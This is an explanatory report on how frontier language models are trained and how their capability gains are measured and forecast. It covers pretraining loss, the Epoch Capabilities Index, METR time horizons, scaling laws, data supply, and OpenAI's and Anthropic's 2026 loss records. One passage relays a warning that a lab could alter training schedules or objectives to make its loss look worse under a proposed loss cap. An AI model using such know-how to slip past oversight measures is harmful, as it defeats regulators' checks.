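# Forecasting AI capability gains from pretraining and post-training

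## How a frontier model is trained and how its abilities are measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Nearly all of them are large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that take in a sequence of text and produce more of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models in stages, and each stage can improve separately. A new model may be better because it learned from more data at the start, because its developers trained it for longer on hard problems at the end, or because its users let it work for an hour instead of a minute. Forecasts of AI progress depend on how much each of these contributes and how much more it could contribute. Much of the disagreement between forecasters is about whether finished models would keep getting better if the first stage stopped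 improving, and for how long.

### From raw text to a working agent

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and code, and a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of such adjustments, the result is a base model. It has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, but it only continues text. Given an exam question, it may continue with the answer or with more exam questions.

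Many developers then add mid-training, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from selected or synthetic data such as worked mathematics problems, good code and long documents. The resulting model is still a text predictor, but it has had more training in the areas that later stages draw on.

Supervised fine-tuning turns the predictor into a model that responds to requests. Developers pair example prompts with good responses, written by people or other models, and train the network to reproduce those responses. When given an exam question, the resulting model answers it and stops.

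In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts at a task rather than from supplied responses. A grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the better attempts more likely. If the model tries one mathematics problem eight times and a program finds three of the final answers correct, the update raises the probability of the steps in those three attempts and lowers it for the other five. Pretraining provides a correct answer at every token, whereas a single RL score may cover thousands of tokens, so each score takes far more computation than each pretraining answer. Microsoft AI's (2026) technical report on its model MAI-Thinking-1 shows results on competition mathematics, programming puzzles and software repair rising over many thousands of RL steps. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan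 (2026), lists being helpful, honest and harmless among the things RL teaches, as well as skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

After that, the weights usually stay fixed, and the model runs inside a scaffold (also called a "harness"), the software that lets it run programs, search the web, keep notes or call on other copies of itself. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it. This is a useful first approximation, but researchers still dispute whether RL only gives the model access to what it already has or also adds something new.

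### Pretraining loss

Pretraining has its own yardstick. Take a text the model has never seen, go through it token by token, and note the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens predicted, and each p is the probability of the true token given everything before it. Raschka illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.20 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The negative logarithms are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91, and their average is 2.84. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 17. The model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among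 17 equally likely tokens. The loss, 2.84, is the logarithm of the perplexity, so it is also called log-perplexity. A model that doubled all three probabilities would have a loss of 2.15.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats prediction and compression as the same thing in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and mathematically they are. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, so the three predicted words above take about 12.3 bits, and would take fewer with a better predictor. Pachocki thinks most of the other techniques in AI harness the intelligence that comes from training this compressor. If that is right, the base model's loss deserves close attention even when nobody uses the model directly.

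A loss figure is hard to interpret, however, without knowing which text and tokenizer were used. A model will score a lower loss on computer code than on poetry, because code is full of repeated names and closing brackets that are easy to predict. The tokenizer matters because the formula divides by the number of tokens. Suppose a second tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate". Since "olate" is almost certain after "choc", a model using this tokenizer can give the whole sentence the same probability as the first model did. Its total is spread over four tokens instead of three, so its loss is 2.13 instead of 2.84, even though its predictions are no better. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes instead removes most of this distortion. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, which compares 19 models on a collection of Wikipedia articles, finds that tokenizer differences shift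 measured perplexity by up to 21.6%.

Both problems affect the loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of unseen text drawn from its own code, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Anthropic uses its own data and units, so Kaplan thinks the shapes of the two curves can be compared but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer it adopted with GPT-4o, in which case figures from before and after the change would not be directly comparable.

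Loss can also fail to reflect a model's ability at all. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss is infinite. Nobody would build such a model by accident, but a lab that switched to a training objective other than next-token prediction could make loss a less reliable measure in less obvious ways. A larger problem is that the measure omits everything that happens after pretraining. As Kaplan points out, it does not depend on RL at all.

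### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Any one benchmark distinguishes models only within a narrow range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, and that good models are also hard to tell apart once they all score close to 100%. They address this by combining many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

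The statistics come from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare people who sat different tests. Epoch AI fits this formula to all its results at once:

score(m, b) = σ( α(b) × (C(m) − D(b)) )

C(m) is the capability of model m, and D(b) is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α(b) sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the observed scores. The ECI is C after rescaling.

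A few rows from Epoch's data show how the stitching works. GSM8K consists of school word problems, the OTIS Mock AIME imitates an American mathematics competition, and FrontierMath contains research-level problems.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 95.0 | 7% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
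| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (medium setting) | 138.6 | – | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5 (medium setting) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

Falcon-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but GPT-4 shares one test with each, which links them. Epoch AI set the scale by convention, stretching and shifting the raw results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and a model's score can change slightly when other models' results are added.

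Models with nearly the same ECI can differ widely on individual benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1, running without extended reasoning, has the same ECI as o3-mini to within a hundredth of a point, but it scored 40% on the Mock AIME and o3-mini scored 64%. Presumably Claude Opus 4.1 did better on other benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can receive a low ECI despite being very good in its own field, and that developers can inflate a model's ECI by tuning it to particular benchmarks.

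Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adopted Epoch's code and fitted it to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so an AECI of 150 does not mean the same thing as an ECI of 150.

### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sorts tasks by how long they take a person, because it wanted a measure that people could relate to ordinary work. One of its researchers describes the procedure in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. A short task might be to pick out which of several files probably holds a password, which takes a few seconds. A medium-length task might be to write a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a small data file. One of the longest tasks in the original set was to repair a neural network whose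 internal word representations someone had scrambled, which takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

METR has people with relevant expertise attempt many of the tasks and estimates the length of the rest. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that one slow person does not dominate: times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give 60 minutes, where the ordinary average would be 70. It then fits the same S-shaped curve as before, with the logarithm of task length in the place of difficulty:

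P(success) = σ( β × (log₂ h − log₂ t) )

Here t is how long the task takes people, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, if β were 0.8 and the horizon were two hours, the model would complete about 92% of 15-minute tasks and 17% of eight-hour tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes. This does not mean the model works unattended for five hours or can do any five-hour job.

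Most of the tasks involve software, data or security, partly because METR worries most about those abilities and partly because a program can check the answers. Real work is messier than these tasks. In a March 2026 entry in its *Notes*, METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this problem with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

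### The missing unit

A deeper objection to both measures is that neither has a natural unit of ability. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, only shifted and stretched. A different curve could fit the data about as well and would space the same models differently. Time horizon is measured in minutes and has a true zero, but ability need not be proportional to minutes of human work. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. If ability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would have been larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe.

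The choice of scale also affects how fast progress looks. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it observed that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. Steady progress on the ECI is therefore exponential progress in time horizon for the same models. One argument for time horizons is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a doubling means something outside the laboratory. This argument applies more to economic value than to ability. The ranking of models stays fairly similar across scales, but claims about proportions are less reliable. For example, "RL produced two thirds of the gain" can be true on one scale and false on another.

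### Compute-equivalent gain

One way around the problem is to measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow under the old method to match the benefit of the new one. Suppose models trained with a lab's standard method score 40% on a test after 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, 50% after four times as many, and 60% after sixteen times as many. If a little extra fine-tuning raises the first model's score from 40% to 50%, the compute-equivalent gain is 4, and a rise to 60% would make it 16.

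The figure applies only to a particular test and starting size. The same fine-tuning might be worth a factor of 4 in mathematics and nothing in translation. If the old recipe would hardly ever reach the new score at any model size, the factor is an extrapolation to sizes nobody has trained.

### Three senses of a frozen base

"What if base models stopped improving?" can mean at least three things.

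In the strictest sense, the weights never change again, so any further gains must come from inference compute and scaffolds. The evidence is cleanest here because anyone with access can run the same model in two ways. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on the Mock AIME without extended reasoning and 78% with a reasoning budget of about 32,000 tokens. However, earlier training had taught the model to use those tokens, so the experiment does not show how longer reasoning would affect a model without that training.

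In the second sense, a lab keeps one base model and gives it new post-training. The best evidence is a pair of models with a documented common base, or test scores taken at intervals during a single RL run. Companies seldom disclose which base a product uses, so outsiders often have to infer it. The usual example is OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports nearly equal pretraining losses for the two models, but capability scores of 127 and 149. The similar losses are consistent with a shared base, but also with two different bases of the same quality.

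That second possibility is the third sense, in which labs keep training new base models but the new ones predict text no better than the old. The natural evidence is loss records, though differences in data and tokenizers make them hard to compare. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's record this way, with little change in loss over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A new base model can still be better in ways that don't show up in its loss on one set of text. It may be cheaper to run, which also makes every RL attempt cheaper, or it may know about more recent events. Gains over such a period therefore can't all be credited to post-training.

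Mid-training makes the second and third senses harder to tell apart, since a lab can leave pretraining alone and still teach the network a great deal by next-token prediction. The third sense is closest to current policy. Pachocki has proposed that labs agree on common limits based partly on loss, and such a cap would still allow post-training. Larsen and colleagues are unsure how far post-training needs better base models, but they find it plausible that existing ones are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

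## Pretraining: what lowers the loss and how fast it has fallen

A lab can lower pretraining loss by training a larger network, using more data, or finding methods that make better use of the same compute. For almost three years after GPT-4, the loss of OpenAI's base models fell slowly, and in 2026 it began to fall several times faster. How long base models can keep improving depends on how much further labs can increase compute and data and improve their methods, and on what changed in 2026.

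### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to predict a base model's loss before anyone trained it. At the company DeepMind they trained more than 400 networks, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. One formula fitted the results well:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

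N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "I really like" could continue with "chocolate" or "tea". The second term is the added loss from having a finite network, with A = 406.4 and a = 0.34. The third is the added loss from having finite data, with B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, because each weight takes part in roughly six operations per token.

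The team built a model called Chinchilla to test its results, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. The network penalty comes to 0.083 and the data penalty to 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.937. Now suppose a lab has ten times the compute and divides it evenly, so that the network and the data both grow by a factor of 3.16. The loss falls to 1.865, which is less than 4% lower. Further tenfold steps achieve less:

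| Training compute (operations) | Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | – |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 |

Each step lowers the loss by only about 70% as much as the one before, so the loss curve gradually flattens even when compute grows exponentially. To keep the loss falling at a steady rate, a lab has to increase compute faster than exponentially. In this example, the first fall of 0.072 takes a 10-fold increase in compute. A second fall of the same size takes a further 35-fold increase, and a third takes a further increase of about 3,500-fold. No amount of compute can produce a fourth, because it would take the loss below E.

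These small differences are averages over every token, most of which are easy to predict. If the model already predicts closing brackets and common words almost perfectly, a small fall in the average loss can reflect a large improvement on the few tokens that depend on knowing a fact or following an argument.

The constants are less certain than the shape of the curve. Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, refitted the formula to data recovered from the original paper's charts and got an E of about 1.82. With their constants, the first tenfold step lowers the loss by only 0.053. The constants also depend on the text and tokenizer, so they don't apply to OpenAI's loss on its own code. The last row of the table is a long extrapolation, because its network is about 140 times as large as the biggest one Hoffmann and colleagues used in their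 fit.

### Compute to 2030

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs grows by a factor of four to five each year. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI examined four possible limits on this growth: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and latency. Latency matters because training updates happen in sequence and each has to wait for signals to travel between chips, so at some point adding chips no longer shortens the run. They found that power was the tightest constraint and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. In a later Epoch AI report, *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), Owen extended existing trends and reached a similar figure of around 10²⁹.

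Labs may choose to do smaller pretraining runs than they feasibly could. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it was getting better returns from post-training. Labs also need their chips for experiments and serving customers, so total compute can grow quickly without any one pretraining run growing at the same pace.

Measured by loss alone, the benefit of a run that large would also be modest. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a 2,000-fold increase in compute, from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁹ operations, lowers the loss from 1.804 to 1.727, which is about the same fall as from the first tenfold step in the table.

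### The supply of text

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, split between network size and data in Chinchilla's proportions, would need about 800 trillion tokens, which may be more text than exists. Villalobos, Ho, Sevilla and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for the benefit of repeating some of it. They expected training sets to reach the size of the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

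In the 2022 version of the same paper, Villalobos and colleagues expected labs to use up high-quality text before 2026. They later revised this forecast, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved to be good training material, and partly because of new evidence on repeating text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush, Barak and colleagues, 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on fresh text. After that, the value of each further repetition declines towards zero.

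On the other hand, labs now use up text faster than Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight implies. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by this standard, because a smaller network trained on more text is cheaper to run, both during RL and for customers. With 10²⁶ operations, a lab following Chinchilla's ratio would train a network of about 900 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens. With 100 times as many tokens per weight, it would train about 90 billion weights on 180 trillion tokens. A lab at this extreme could already be using a large share of Villalobos and colleagues' estimated stock.

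By the formula, running out of text would raise the loss only slightly. Suppose a lab has 2 × 10²⁹ operations but only 300 trillion tokens. If it uses the remaining compute to train a larger network, its predicted loss is only about 0.006 higher than with 800 trillion tokens. But the network would have about 110 trillion weights instead of 41 trillion, so it would be nearly three times as expensive to run. For a company that wants to do RL on the model and sell access to it, this could matter more than the loss.

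Labs can also make more text, most simply by having a model rewrite existing web pages in a cleaner form. Kang, Ardalani, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text. When the data budget was large, models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on textbook-style synthetic text led to notably higher loss in many areas.

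Training on other models' output can make models gradually deteriorate, but this seems unlikely to happen in practice because labs have no reason to throw away their human text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that rare kinds of text disappeared and quality fell over successive generations, but in their main experiments synthetic data largely replaced the human data at each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer, Dey and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added the synthetic data to it, and the collapse did not occur. It is still unclear how much new information synthetic text adds. Patel and Han regard this as a crucial question, though they know of no particular reason to expect synthetic data to fail. Images and video could also extend the supply of training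 data.

### Better methods

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less compute a lab needs to reach the same loss. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 across the interval. Multiplying the central estimate by Epoch's figure for growth in compute gives 11 to 14 times as much "effective compute" each year, a little more than one row of the table above.

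*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that methods do not improve as steadily or help everyone as equally as an average like this suggests. The estimates of Ho and colleagues imply a total gain of about 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model to measure how much each contributed. The improvements they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10 times, and they estimated from other papers that the rest would add less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

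Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they repeated the comparison at several sizes. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, had a growing advantage over the older LSTM design as compute increased. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed at 10²⁰ operations, and that this advantage doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute. At 10²⁶ operations, the method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 16, so a researcher who tests it only on small models will badly underestimate it. By extrapolating to the largest runs, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain. Most of this came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Another large part came from Hoffmann and colleagues' discovery that earlier labs had been training networks that were too large on too little data.

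Patel and Han's experiment covers a later period and separates changes in data from changes in models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a network and a public collection of training text. They then trained many combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever training data most resembled it. The improvement in data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in models to using 3.7 times as much. The two improvements were largely independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

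If the two factors multiply, they give a gain of about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. This is well below Ho and colleagues' 2.8, and scale is a plausible reason. Patel and Han's largest runs used ten million times less compute than a run of 10²⁶ operations. Patel and Han suggest that the model improvements were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or exhausting the chips' memory. A small experiment cannot detect that benefit. They also think better data may matter less for large networks, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. Data may therefore be less dominant at the frontier than in their experiments.

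Extending a yearly rate of progress to 2030 is therefore risky. If some of the largest gains appear only as training runs grow, a slowdown in compute would also slow measured progress in methods. There is also a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed collection of text.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's record covers 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Pachocki published it in November 2026 even though it helps competitors. Loss on the company's code fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, when an unreleased model was at 0.732. These figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. GPT-4o's perplexity was 2.5, which means its average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. The unreleased model's perplexity was 2.1.

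Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham of METR fitted two connected straight lines to these losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from about four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Under the scaling law, steady growth in compute should have flattened the curve. General ability scores show no matching change in trend.

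The slow period partly reflects which base models OpenAI chose to build products on, so its points are not 13 separate attempts to build a better base model. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of 0.904, and o3 has 0.902. GPT-4.5 had already reached 0.876 in February 2025, two months before o3 came out. OpenAI still used a base model that was worse at prediction for o3, its next major reasoning model, presumably because GPT-4.5 was large and expensive to run. Mowshowitz puts GPT-5.5 at about the same level as GPT-4.5, so most of the recent fall came after GPT-5.5.

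### Anthropic's loss record

Anthropic responded in December 2026 with its own series. 机器之心 gives these values, in Anthropic's own units:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
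| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The fall in loss in 2026 appears milder than the plunge 机器之心 describes. The loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and at a rate of 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November. 机器之心 puts the release of Fable 5.2 in September, which would make the second rate 0.031 a year. The acceleration is clearer among the unreleased models, whose loss fell by 0.013 between August and November, or 0.052 a year. That is about two and a half times the long-run rate, but it is based on three models over three months. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers also see a faster fall at Anthropic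 in 2026, though a less clear one than at OpenAI.

Public releases lag behind unreleased models. Anthropic had a model with a loss of 0.238 in August, before it released Fable 5.2, its first public model at about that level. A constant delay would shift the whole curve without changing its slope. But if a lab started releasing its models sooner after pretraining, a curve based on release dates would become steeper even if research had not sped up.

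### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

Larger training runs can hardly explain most of the fall in loss. GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of what size alone can do. When it came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access to the model, wrote that each 0.5 in the version number meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. The loss fell by 0.028 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 and by another 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If every tenfold increase in compute still lowered the loss by 0.028, Astra would have needed more than 10,000 times GPT-4.5's compute, and diminishing returns would raise that figure further. The largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible for 2030 was 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, and GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 may have been an unusually inefficient run, so scale may lower the loss more than this comparison suggests, but hardly by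 enough to explain most of the fall.

A better explanation, at least for the timing, is that OpenAI had a backlog of improvements. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Meanwhile it kept improving its methods and acquiring chips, but it could not turn either into a much better base model. Once it had solved the problem, it could apply all the improvements together and then scale up quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, known internally as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2. Outsiders think the largest runs take three or four months, so there was time for one or more larger runs, possibly overlapping.

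This account fits the sharpness of the break and helps explain the difference between the labs. METR's researchers note that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, so OpenAI had more catching up to do. If the backlog is the main cause, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up, and a longer average is a better guide to the future than either of METR's two slopes. From GPT-4o to Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.057 a year, which is about two and a half times the slow rate and a little over a third of the fast one. There was no sign of a slowdown by November: the gap between Astra and the unreleased model equals about two months of progress at the fast rate.

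AI systems may also have helped with the research. Improving training data largely involves training small models on different mixtures and comparing the results. Patel and Han, citing the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, say that automated researchers could do this well. But if a large run takes three or four months, OpenAI must have settled most of the methods for a March 2026 model during 2025, when AI systems did less of the research. AI assistance is a more plausible cause of the later improvements. Anthropic's unreleased models are some evidence for this, since their loss also fell faster and Anthropic had no comparable backlog. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI probably drove much of a related speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores but cited no decisive evidence.

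The acceleration might also be partly an artefact of measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worries that this explains the shape of OpenAI's curve. Mowshowitz doubts it but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A small test set makes each figure less precise, but all the models are tested on the same text, so some of the error cancels out in comparisons between them. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a fall this large.

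OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, so the switch cannot have caused a break in 2026, but it could have made the earlier period look flatter than it was. The new tokenizer tends to use fewer tokens for the same text, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the record leaves out some real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the slow rate of 0.022 is too low and the true acceleration is smaller than sevenfold.

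A change in the training data is harder to rule out. OpenAI measures loss only on its own code, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the things labs still work on. If OpenAI began to include more code in pretraining, or code more like its own, the measured loss would fall faster than the loss on ordinary prose. That would be a real improvement, and useful to a company that sells coding tools, but narrower than the curve suggests. OpenAI could test this explanation by publishing the same models' losses on several other kinds of text.

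Labs usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a pretraining run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan warns that a lab facing a limit on loss could change this schedule, or add other training objectives, to make its loss look worse without harming the finished model. The same choices can shift points on a historical record of loss even when nobody intends to mislead.

The acceleration is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, because Anthropic's series uses different text and different units and also shows some speeding up. But that series gives little support for a factor as large as seven. Most likely, base models really are improving faster than in 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's backlog, perhaps with some help from the choice of test text, makes the change look larger than it is.

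### How much compute the best models need

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, as 机器之心 reports. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2022. So some of the best models of 2026 used less than five times as much training compute as GPT-4, even though growth at Epoch's trend would have multiplied compute several hundredfold in those four years. This is a reason to give methods more weight relative to compute.

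Kaplan says the total compute in a training run is a much poorer guide to a model's ability than its loss, because better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer could conceivably stay at the frontier without ever training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This is awkward for regulators because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for their rules on frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵.

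The scaling law can be used to estimate roughly how much better methods alone would lower the loss. If efficiency keeps doubling every eight months, its historical rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2030 will match a run with 64 times as much compute using 2026's methods. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, this lowers the loss by 0.053. Keeping 2026's methods but using 2,000 times as much compute, for the largest run that Epoch AI thinks feasible, lowers it by 0.077. Better methods alone would therefore provide about two thirds of the benefit of the larger run, and the model would still be cheap to run.

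Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. The figure of 10²⁶ covers only the run that produced the finished model, not the many smaller runs the lab used to work out how to train it. A lab cut off from new chips would therefore also find fewer new methods. If it could still run experiments but only small training runs, it would miss the methods that help only at larger sizes.

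A limit on the size of training runs would therefore slow the improvement of base models but not stop it. Postponing pretraining has a more direct effect. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models' weights from theft. If other labs do the same, future loss records will partly reflect the labs' decisions as well as their abilities.

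## Mid-training: the stage added between pretraining and reinforcement learning

A lab that postpones its next pretraining run can still train its existing base model on more text, which is called mid-training. The scale is sometimes very large. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5, for example, was mid-trained on about 1.55 trillion tokens. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024.

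### Why labs added the stage

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), which describes mid-training at the chip company NVIDIA, explains that much of the material software agents need fits neither pretraining nor supervised fine-tuning. Labs usually pretrain on sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to save compute, but a whole software project with its history can run to hundreds of thousands. Pretraining text also contains almost no agent transcripts, step-by-step records of a model using tools to complete a task. Fine-tuning can include these transcripts, but NVIDIA's team, like several other groups, found that a very long fine-tuning stage leaves a model with less to gain from reinforcement learning.

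Another reason for mid-training is that RL needs some successful attempts to start from. If a model fails a problem on all eight attempts, every attempt gets the same score, so RL has no better attempt to reinforce. Training on worked solutions beforehand makes a first success more likely.

### A published recipe

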